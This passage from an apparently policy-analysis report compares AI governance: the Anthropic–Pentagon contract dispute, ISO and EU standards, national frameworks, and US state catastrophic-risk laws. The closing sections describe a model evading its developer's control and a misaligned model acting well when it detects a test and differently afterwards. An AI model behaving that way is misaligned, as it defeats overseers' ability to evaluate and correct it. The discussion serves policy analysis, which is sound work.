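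Other law restricts both uses, but less than calling them "illegal" suggests. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's phone location history from a telephone company. Federal agencies have nevertheless bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An agency could combine this data with other records and use AI to search it all, and its lawyers might well call each step lawful. The Department's own directive on weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Department can rewrite it because it is a policy, not a statute.

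Anthropic's contract therefore limited the Department where Congress had not, but it protected the public poorly. The company could not detect a breach, and the people under surveillance were not parties to the contract and would have had little chance of enforcing it. The Department could also use another company, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. A company may also change its terms when it needs the revenue or gets a new owner. However, the Department had to ask Anthropic to remove the clause, and Anthropic's refusal made the disagreement public.

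### Should elected governments decide?

Many people who dislike mass surveillance may still object to a company setting the rules. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, said a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk).

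This argument doesn't depend on trusting the current administration. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. If the few companies that make the most capable models all adopted the same restrictions, those restrictions would work much like law, though no legislature had debated them. A company might also forbid uses that most citizens support, such as defending an ally the company dislikes.

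The argument is convincing against a supplier that tries to direct operations, but weaker against one that states its terms in advance and lets the customer leave. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier, and Judge Lin held that the Department was free to choose one. Thayer also accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The remaining dispute is whether the government may punish a company for the terms on which it declines.

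"Elected government" also includes more than the Department. Hegseth is an appointed official, and he introduced the "any lawful use" policy by memorandum. Where Congress has passed no rule, a clause that allows all lawful uses leaves the decision largely to the department that wants to use the system. People who think elected representatives should decide have good reason to want Congress to legislate.

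Congress has first addressed AI in weapons. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In October the Center for American Progress called for broader limits in the same bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). A rule on lethal force would settle only one of Anthropic's two objections. The other, surveillance of Americans, would need its own rule, preferably one that covers data the government buys and lets the people being watched go to court.

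## International technical standards and whose risks they count

Laws on AI often state an aim and leave the technical detail to standards. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy for a high-risk hiring tool. A standard can specify how the developer should choose a measure of accuracy, run the tests and record the results. The best-known international AI standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies.

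### How a standard acquires legal force

The EU has the most formal procedure, which the European Commission described in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks a European standards organisation for a standard, which the organisation's experts draft. If the Commission finds that the standard satisfies the law, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The cited text is called a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a developer who follows it complies with the corresponding part of the law (a "presumption of conformity"). A developer can use another method but then has to show that it meets the law's requirements.

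The EU has used harmonised standards for product safety since 1985. According to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, the AI Act is the first law to use them to show compliance with fundamental rights. A laboratory can test how easily a toy catches fire, but it has no comparable test for whether a welfare check is unfair.

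Elsewhere, a ministry can give a standard force by requiring a certificate from anyone who bids for a contract. NIST's generative-AI profile already has some legal weight in Texas, and TC260's framework may gain some in China. World Trade Organization rules also generally require members to base technical regulations for products on international standards where suitable ones exist. ISO's definitions can therefore influence rules in countries that had little part in writing the definitions.

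### Risk as an effect on objectives

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its work with AI. Outside auditors can certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001 but not under ISO/IEC 23894, which only gives advice.

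ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, a general guide that defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is a deviation from what the organisation expected, for better or worse. Similarly, ISO/IEC 42001 has an organisation set objectives for its AI and identify what could help or hinder it in achieving them. In both standards, the objectives are the organisation's own. Schuett quotes ISO 31000's definition of risk management: "coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk".

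Suppose a benefits agency wants to save €45 million a year and uses software to find households that no longer qualify. The agency stops paying 10,000 households that had each received €5,000 a year.

| Invented case | Households | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Not entitled to the benefit | 8,000 | €40 million |
| Entitled, and win an appeal | 600 | none |
| Entitled, but never appeal | 1,400 | €7 million |
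| Total | 10,000 | €47 million |

The agency beats its target. Against that target, the 600 successful appeals are a risk because they reduce the savings and take up staff time. A lawsuit or a critical newspaper story would also be a risk. But the 1,400 households that never appeal help the agency, which would have missed its target without them. If the agency had expected about 2,000 wrong decisions, those decisions are not a deviation from its plan.

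Software that made no errors could also save the agency money, for instance by cutting off every family that returned a form one day late. If the rules allowed this, few families would win an appeal, so the agency would record even less risk.

Under the same definition, an agency whose objective was to pay everyone who is entitled would count all 2,000 households as failures. But the agency, rather than the claimants, chooses the objective.

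### Assessing effects on other people

Defenders of the ISO standards can reply that the standards do cover the claimants. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI could affect individuals, groups and societies, and to consider the results in its risk assessments. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to distinguish effects on the business from effects on individuals and on society. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives detailed guidance on these impact assessments, including when to carry them out and how to document benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse.

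The standards do take outsiders into account. An agency that followed them properly would have to consider the households that might wrongly lose their money. A written estimate could also help a court or a journalist later.

But the agency still decides how much risk to accept and whether to show the assessment to claimants. An auditor checks whether the agency has the required procedures and follows them. The agency could therefore record that 1,400 families would probably lose money they were owed, decide that the savings justified this, and keep its certificate. ISO/IEC 42005 does not prevent this because the standard is guidance.

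### Why the EU is writing its own standards

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), argues that international standards "tend to focus on protecting the objectives of organisations using AI", whereas the Act is meant to protect individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. The JRC also wanted standards to cover particular products, not just how an organisation is run. It noted that guidance alone cannot support a presumption of conformity, and that many existing standards did not cover generative AI.

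The European Commission later examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It ruled the standard unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the two management systems. A company can still use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise its work, and the JRC thought European standards could reuse some of the standard's clauses.

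Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. In 2024 the committee declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the specific European context, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

The committee's draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Under this definition, the 1,400 households' loss counts as a harm even though the agency gains from it. Foreseeable misuse can be intentional under the draft, so a developer should consider customers who might deliberately use a system for something other than its stated purpose.

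The draft nevertheless leaves developers with the hardest decision, which is how much risk to accept. They must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft specifies no level. This is partly sensible, since no single level would suit both exam software and border control, and a committee of technical experts has no democratic mandate to decide how much interference with rights is tolerable. But it gives the decision to the developer instead of a parliament, so a benefits agency that built its own software would set its own criteria.

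Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every required step to detect and address bias "and then the harm may still be there". Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, acknowledged in his interview with the group that a focus on process makes outcomes harder to enforce.

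### Progress by late 2026

JTC 21 has finished one of the main standards that the Act needs, while others are still drafts.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted in July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |

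The adoption date of EN 18286 comes from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, which gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard takes effect. The presumption of conformity begins only when the Official Journal cites the standard, not when the standard takes effect. In February the Commission said it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from around the time of the approval vote, still listed EN 18286 as "not harmonized".

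If CEN and CENELEC keep to the May 2027 date in *prEN 18229-1* (2026), developers will have about six months before the main high-risk duties apply in December. The Commission will need part of that time for its own review.

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that they can skip the usual formal vote on a draft if its public consultation goes well. They will then deal with any comments in the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also planned a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that these measures could undermine consensus. Developers benefit from having a standard sooner, but if a claimants' group found a serious gap during the consultation, developers could rely on the uncorrected version until the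 next one appeared.

### National bodies in India, Brazil and Kenya

National standards bodies can send experts to the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI (SC 42) and vote on its drafts. Each participating country has one vote, but a large delegation can do much more of the drafting than a small one. National bodies can also adopt the finished texts or write their own.

The Bureau of Indian Standards represents India at ISO and has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as an Indian standard. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of India's telecommunications department, has written its own standards. Its voluntary 2023 fairness standard has three steps: assess the risk of bias, set thresholds for the chosen fairness measures, and test the system against them. The centre has also worked on a standard for robustness, a system's ability to keep working when data is poor or someone attacks it.

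In Telangana, these tests might have shown whether Samagra Vedika's false matches were more common in some communities, but they would not have changed how the state cancelled ration cards.

The Brazilian Association of Technical Standards (ABNT), a private non-profit organisation, is Brazil's member of ISO and published a Brazilian version of ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024. Certifying São Paulo's Smart Sampa camera system, like auditing it, might reduce its errors but would not limit whom the cameras scan.

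In 2024, the Kenya Bureau of Standards, a state body, released its draft code of practice for AI applications and invited comments. A local code, though not binding, could reflect Kenyan conditions better than an imported text. For example, it could include standards for the treatment of people who label data, which the national strategy leaves out.

None of the three countries has a vote in CEN or CENELEC, whose members are 34 European countries. A Kenyan company that wants to sell a hiring tool in the EU may therefore end up following a standard that no Kenyan body could vote on.

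### Who sits on the committees

Nobody outside JTC 21 can say exactly who writes its standards, because it does not publish a list of its members with their employers. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people who said they were involved, many of them through LinkedIn:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
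| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among them. National bodies appoint the experts, so a multinational can join through its branches in several countries. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

The count covers less than half of the committee, which has more than 300 experts according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. It may also overrepresent people who advertise their work online, such as consultants. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that industry was still in the majority. A year later, it cited a survey of the committee which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than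 half. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission didn't give a response rate in its reply. An "independent" could also be a consultant with corporate clients, so the survey doesn't establish whether industry has lost its majority.

Industry has good reasons to take part, since developers know how their systems work and will have to apply the standards. The EU also funds other participants. For work on standards of all kinds, ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million. An association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for the risk standard. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights also take part.

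However, the Commission named no organisation that specifically represents welfare claimants, migrants or people under police surveillance. These people can comment on drafts during the public consultation, but by then the experts have already chosen the definitions and structure. Groups without paid staff would also struggle to attend years of technical meetings.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman and asked for members' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting minutes to be made public. The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and that applying its own conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI developers whose expertise the committee needs. The Commission's objection to excluding developers is fair, but it doesn't justify keeping their employers' names secret.

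On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them and is working to involve civil society more, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage standards bodies to be more open, but she cannot force it to adopt her suggestions.

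## What the six approaches leave ungoverned

The table applies the five questions from the opening section to each jurisdiction's AI laws, strategies and guidelines, but not to constitutions or general data-protection law. "Binding" means somebody has a legal duty to prevent or limit the harm, even if the duty starts later. "Named" means an official text, including a bill that has not passed, mentions the harm without creating such a duty. "Unnamed" means the texts do not mention the harm.

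| | Harm from faulty systems | Harm without any error | Who carries binding duties | Harm by the state | Remedy for the person affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding | Binding for listed uses | Mostly developers | Binding, except for national security | Complaint; explanation of some decisions |
| Brazil | Named | Named | Nobody until the bill passes | Named | None until the bill passes |
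| India | Named | Named for private actors | Online platforms, for AI-generated content | Unnamed | Faster takedown of some content |
| Kenya | Named | Named | Nobody | Named, without identifying an agency | None yet |
| China | Binding for public chatbots | Binding for companies | Companies | Unnamed, apart from careless leaks | Opting out of personalised recommendations |
| United States (federal) | Binding on agencies | Binding on agencies | Federal agencies | Binding, except for national-security systems | Appeal against an agency's decision |

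All six governments name faulty systems as a risk, and three impose a binding duty to prevent them. India and China leave out wrongdoing by the state almost entirely. The EU and the United States bind public bodies but exempt much of what their security agencies do.

There are known cases of the uses that the six approaches omit. For *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), researchers in 135 countries looked for credible evidence that governments had used AI for purposes such as mass biometric surveillance, social scoring or discriminatory public services. They found it in 35, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, the United States and six EU members. More than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance. The list partly reflects how easy each government is to investigate. Hungary is not on it, although its parliament extended police facial recognition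 to every infraction during the study period, November 2023 to September 2025.

### Five recurring gaps

Police and security agencies have the widest exceptions. Brazil's bill exempts only defence, and Kenya's planned impact assessments have no exemption for the police, but neither is in force. The EU's ban on live facial recognition is the strictest rule on police use already in force in any of the six, but police can still search recorded footage.

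Only the EU and China have rules for AI systems that cause harm while working as intended, at least when the wrongdoer is a company. A European employer may not use software to infer its workers' emotions, and a Chinese delivery platform must protect riders' pay when it designs the algorithm that sets it. Elsewhere, governments mostly prepare workers for AI rather than regulate employers. Adams and colleagues found frameworks on retraining in 72 countries but on labour protection in only 39.

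Public procurement could close part of this gap, because most agencies buy AI and a buyer can insist on audits, access to data and a right to cancel. Only 26% of the countries in the index have a framework for fair and accountable purchasing of AI. Fifteen have both a policy and some activity to carry it out, including Brazil, Chile and the United States but not China, India or Kenya. Chile's directive covers purchases from defining the problem to managing the contract, and includes bias mitigation and algorithmic auditing.

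Even good purchasing rules mainly protect the buyer from a bad product. A city that followed Chile's directive might buy more accurate cameras and still use them to monitor demonstrators. Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense was unusual because it restricted what the buyer could do.

None of the six AI frameworks gives suppliers a binding duty towards the people on whom foreign customers use their products. For example, a European company may sell a live facial recognition system to a police force on another continent. The exceptions come from other kinds of law. Kenyan courts accepted jurisdiction over Meta in the content moderators' cases, and in 2019 the United States restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies over surveillance in Xinjiang.

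According to the text of the AI Act in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act also does not cover a system outside the EU market if its output is used in the EU only for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could therefore buy the results of a foreign company's face searches without either having duties under the Act.

Gradual effects are the hardest to govern with the usual tools, because incident reports cover discrete events and an impact assessment covers one system at one organisation. São Paulo added thousands of cameras, and the harm did not come from any single one. China and Kenya name more of these effects than the others do, and China plans to monitor AI's impact on jobs. Brazil, China and Kenya are among only seven developing countries in the index that have both a framework on AI's environmental impact and some activity under it. Worldwide,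 83% of such frameworks are non-binding.

Public indifference does not seem to explain these gaps. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to identify and classify the harms reported in 31,252 English-language articles from outlets in six countries. The sample excludes paywalled articles. Socioeconomic and environmental risks received the most coverage overall, though less in India than in most of the other countries. The paper argues that risk-based regulation concentrates on the technology itself and overlooks harms that arise from its interaction with society.

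### What earlier comparisons counted

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compared how governments and companies name risks. Researchers read eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They worked line by line, without language models, and sorted the risks into 314 detailed categories within 45 broader ones. The EU's data-protection regulation and AI Act mention 23 of the 45 broader categories, but the AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to only seven. China's rules also mention 23. For President Biden's executive order, the study gives two different counts, 16 and 20.

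These counts reflect how many risks are named more than how well people are protected from them. Of the 314 categories, 132 come from pairing every item on one list with every item on another, such as each kind of privacy violation with each type of sensitive data. The company documents are mostly acceptable-use policies, which list what customers may not do with a model, so a taxonomy built from them will include many kinds of wrongdoing by users but few by the companies themselves.

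AIR 2024 found that no company's policy covered the use of AI to disempower workers. Among the government texts, it found this risk only in Biden's order, which has since been revoked. That is odd, because the study included China's 2022 algorithm rules, which protect delivery riders. The coders may have put those rules under another heading, such as violations of specific rights.

In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the most recent national strategies of 56 countries on their emphasis on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They built two measures from these scores. One compares language about ethics and regulation with language about growth and innovation. The other shows how strongly a text stresses delivery, which includes growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure.

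The countries fall into four clusters that do not match the familiar American, European and Chinese models. The United States is grouped with Brazil, China with India, and EU members appear in all four clusters. Antoine and Chalmers note that a country's position depends on which document represents it. For the United States they used the 2025 action plan, but the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have placed it elsewhere.

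Pairing China with India fits the table, since neither government counts the state as a possible wrongdoer. But Indians can take a fundamental-rights claim to the Supreme Court, a difference that a study of strategies cannot detect. Neither comparison recorded who commits a harm or what the affected person can do about it. AIR 2024 could put a hacker and an interior ministry that read the same messages in the same privacy category. In the other study, a strategy could score highly on ethics even if the country's law exempted the police. Al-Maamari's comparison of the EU, the United States, the UK and China has the same limit, because none of its five criteria covers whether the state may be the wrongdoer.

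### Why the gaps recur

Governments write the rules that would restrain them, and in the EU negotiations some sought to limit those rules. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) analyses more than 100 documents from closed meetings of member states' ambassadors. In November 2022 France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments, including Hungary's, later backed the French position. A year later France wrote that police must still be able to search for someone expressing a religious belief or political opinion, for instance by wearing a badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.

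Statewatch's *Plans to loosen controls on law enforcement use of artificial intelligence* describes an earlier French proposal, made while France chaired the Council, to cut police transparency duties. During the talks on the Digital Omnibus, a draft of the governments' position also kept systems provided by police, border and judicial authorities outside the AI Office's supervision, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act*.

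People who do not run police forces tended to write stricter texts. A source in the European Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the fight over national security "was one of the toughest and we lost it". A commission of jurists drafted the Brazilian bill, and Kenya's strategy followed a broad consultation. The American memorandum M-25-21 is a partial counterexample because the White House uses it to impose duties on its own agencies, though not for national security.

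Defects are easier to measure than abuses of power, which may also matter. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses a language model to rate governance documents by the risks they cover. CSET and its partners chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Security vulnerabilities and a lack of robustness are among the most covered risks, while the centralisation of power is among the least covered. The initiative suggests that the availability of technical or legal frameworks might explain the pattern. Most of the documents are American, and the initiative warns against relying on the ratings for "governance failure", a category the model often misapplied.

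Some facts about institutional misuse are easy to count, however. A city knows how many people its cameras scan, but it can work out a false-alarm rate only by checking who each person really was. It is harder to judge how serious a use is. The *Global Index on Responsible AI*, for example, takes 4% off a country's score for one documented category of unacceptable government use and 10% for four or more, regardless of how many people each use affected. The published scores imply that the Netherlands lost the full 10%, yet it came fifth out of 135 countries. A government that had used the same four kinds of system to help detain thousands of people would lose no more. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture the scale of such misuse.

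European legislators used trade and product law as their template. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), gives two articles of the EU treaties as its main legal basis. Most of the Act rests on Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the single market. The limits on police use of biometric identification rest on Article 16, which concerns data protection. Legislators wrote a different kind of rule where they started from a different body of law. China's algorithm regulation suggests the same, since it grew out of the regulation of internet services and restricts how companies treat customers and workers.

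Brazil's bill follows the European template, which dominates binding AI law. Adams and colleagues counted 76 cases since 2024 in which a country gained an enforceable rule on one of the topics they studied, and the AI Act accounted for 51. But product law cannot explain the gaps in India's guidelines or the American framework, which are voluntary and could have covered anything. Product law also did not require the EU to exclude national security so broadly. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law.

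Industry lobbying most clearly affected the duties of companies. In November 2023 France warned the other governments that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role". The final Act lets developers decide whether some systems are high-risk. The European Parliament's lawyers had criticised this approach for leaving companies "a high level of subjectivity". In Brazil, senators dropped worker protections that employers' groups opposed. The recitals that the Council of the EU published for the Digital Omnibus cite a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

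The French warning shows a government using industry's argument, which is weaker evidence of corporate lobbying than a company's own letter would be. Corporate lobbying also explains the policing exemptions less well. Companies that sell to the police benefit from those exemptions, but the documents show interior and security interests pressing for them directly.

Self-interested drafting therefore seems the best explanation for the security gap, and lobbying for some of the gaps in companies' duties. Measurement problems and the product-law template both help explain why the rules leave out gradual effects, since these effects involve no defective product and have no agreed unit of harm. None of the four explanations accounts well for the neglect of procurement. Governments lose bargaining power by neglecting it, so the cause may be inattention or reluctance to publish what they buy.

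### Existing law as a substitute

A lawyer might object that the table leaves out constitutions, administrative law and data-protection law, which already govern what institutions may do, so an AI document need not repeat them. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that it is "not correct" to treat the exceptions in the AI Act as permission, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights.

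Court decisions in several countries support Ekker. Judges stopped SyRI in the Netherlands, restricted Huduma Namba in Kenya and awarded compensation to a wrongly arrested man in São Paulo, all without an AI statute. Existing law may also reach further into national security than the AI Act does. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou of the University of Amsterdam reads the EU court's judgments of 2020 and 2022 as keeping private companies under EU law even when they help with national security. *The AI Act National Security Exception* adds that agencies will find it hard in practice to separate national security from ordinary public security, which leaves courts room to narrow the exclusion.

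The objection fails in China, where courts cannot strike down a law, and it is weak wherever the use is secret. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Maggiore and colleagues that oversight mostly begins after a violation. She added that public-sector AI often affects vulnerable people who are in no position to complain or do not trust anyone to take a complaint seriously.

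The argument that general law already covers institutional misuse would also make accuracy rules for AI unnecessary, because negligence and product-liability law already cover defective software. Governments added testing duties anyway, because a lawsuit comes too late for someone a faulty machine has injured. A family whose food ration stops, or a protester whom the police have identified, has the same reason to want a duty that applies beforehand. For institutional misuse, that duty would mean notifying the people affected, logging searches and getting approval from someone outside the agency. General law can then work, because people will know that they have something to challenge.

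### Tests and records as evidence

Defenders of component rules also reply that the tests and records these rules require can expose abuse as well as error. Technical documentation would have shown an inspector that the Dutch benefits model used nationality. São Paulo's figures on stops let outsiders trace most of the wrongful detentions to outdated warrants.

This works when the abuse leaves a trace in the data and somebody independent can read it. Such access is rare. Adams and colleagues found that 58% of countries have a framework on AI transparency, but they found no evidence of implementation in 60% of those countries. Only 18% of countries require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems. During the Digital Omnibus negotiations, Amnesty International's *Open Letter* complained that both Parliament and the Council wanted the EU database to omit a company's reason for exempting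 its system from the high-risk duties. An outsider would need that reason more than any other entry to contest the exemption.

Canada and Colombia have gone further. Canada requires federal departments to publish information about automated systems they use in decisions about individuals, and keeps a public register of AI uses. A 2025 Colombian directive tells state bodies to publish each system's purpose, data and developer, and regulates access to the source code or a meaningful explanation. The attorney general's office and the ombudsman issued the directive, rather than a ministry that runs the systems.

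Publishing records would help less against an institution that sees nothing wrong with what they show. A police log may accurately list "public order" as the reason for scanning a march. In Xinjiang, officials kept detailed records of the people the policing platform had flagged. Outsiders saw some of those records only through leaks, and testing the software's accuracy would not have revealed that the reasons for flagging them were unjust.

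## How catastrophic-risk rules define the danger

Rules on catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk of very large or irreversible harm, are newer and narrower than the frameworks compared so far. Three American states have passed laws on it: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for models that pose "systemic risk". These rules all bind the companies that build the most capable models, and none clearly covers what a government might do with a model that works as intended.

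### One definition in three states

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk is "virtually identical" to the other two. In each state it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

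- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

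New York's original act used the term "critical harm" and set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Legislators replaced that term with California's "catastrophic risk", as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The words "single incident" exclude many large losses that build up from smaller ones. If fraudsters used a model to cheat two million pensioners out of $600 each over a year, the $1.2 billion loss would probably fall outside the definition because it came from two million separate frauds. It would also fall outside if the fraudsters closely supervised the model.

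All three laws exclude risks from information publicly available elsewhere in similar form, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. The remaining exclusion concerns the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

### Lawful activity of the federal government

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes from catastrophic risk any foreseeable and material risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". A California State Assembly analysis lists this among the exemptions legislators added by amendment. New York and Illinois use the same words.

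If a federal agency let a model attack a foreign power grid without supervision, causing $3 billion in damage, the attack would meet the threshold and match a listed cause. But if the attack were lawful, the developer would not have to cover the risk in its safety framework or report the damage as a catastrophe. An employee who warned California's attorney general about the risk might also lose SB 53's protection against retaliation, because it covers dangers from a "catastrophic risk" and violations of SB 53. California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

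SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, but not unlawful federal activity or the activity of state agencies and foreign governments. A developer must also report any loss of control that kills or injures someone, even if it falls outside that definition. SB 53 does not specify who decides whether federal activity is lawful. A developer may have to rely on the government's own legal opinion, which may be secret.

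Under another clause, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. The "any lawful use" wording that the Department of Defense wanted from Anthropic probably would not conflict with a duty to publish a safety framework, but a secrecy clause could conflict with a duty to report an incident.

Some exclusion of this kind is justified because the US Constitution limits states' power to regulate federal operations. A state that told a company to restrain a lawful military operation would risk a lawsuit it might well lose. The constitutional argument is weaker against a duty to report a risk to a state office. It also doesn't explain why none of the listed causes describes misuse by California's own agencies, which the state can regulate.

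### Systemic risk and the international report

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum for deaths or monetary damage. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

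Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how. Signing is voluntary, but signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. They must always assess four risks:

- **Weapons of mass destruction:** a model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
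- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include risks to privacy and democratic processes, and the concentration of power.

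The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides AI risks into three categories. Malicious use covers manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and criminal content such as scams. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on jobs and human autonomy, though the AI Act uses the same term with a different meaning. California's SB 53 uses nearly the same first two categories, "both malicious uses and malfunctions", but not the third.

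| Listed cause | State laws | Four risks in the EU code | International report | Source of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Biological and chemical | Outsider misuse |
| Cyberattacks | If the model acts without meaningful oversight | Yes | Yes | Outsider misuse, or component failure if nobody ordered the attack |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | Yes | No | No | Component failure, or outsider misuse if someone gave the model the task |
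| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Component failure |
| Manipulation | No | Yes | Yes | Outsider or institutional misuse |
| Scams and other criminal content | No | No | Yes | Outsider misuse |
| Unreliable systems | No | No | Yes | Component failure |
| Job losses and weaker human autonomy | No | No | Yes | Structural risk |

Most of the misuse in the table is by outsiders. The EU code, for example, describes weapons and cyber risks partly in terms of lower barriers for "malicious actors", and a ministry is unlikely to apply that label to itself. Manipulation is the main exception. The code defines it by what someone does and to whom, so it would cover a governing party that used a model to deceive voters as well as a foreign intelligence service that did the same.

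### Is loss of control a component failure?

Loss of control, which does not pass the error-free test, has the form of a component failure because the model departs from what its developer or user intended. The state laws also treat loss of control as a model evading its developer or user, so a model that obeys a developer with bad intentions is still under control.

A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, can behave strategically, acting well when it detects a test and differently afterwards. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a mechanical part such as a valve, because engineers can expect a cracked valve to leak in a pressure test much as it would in service.

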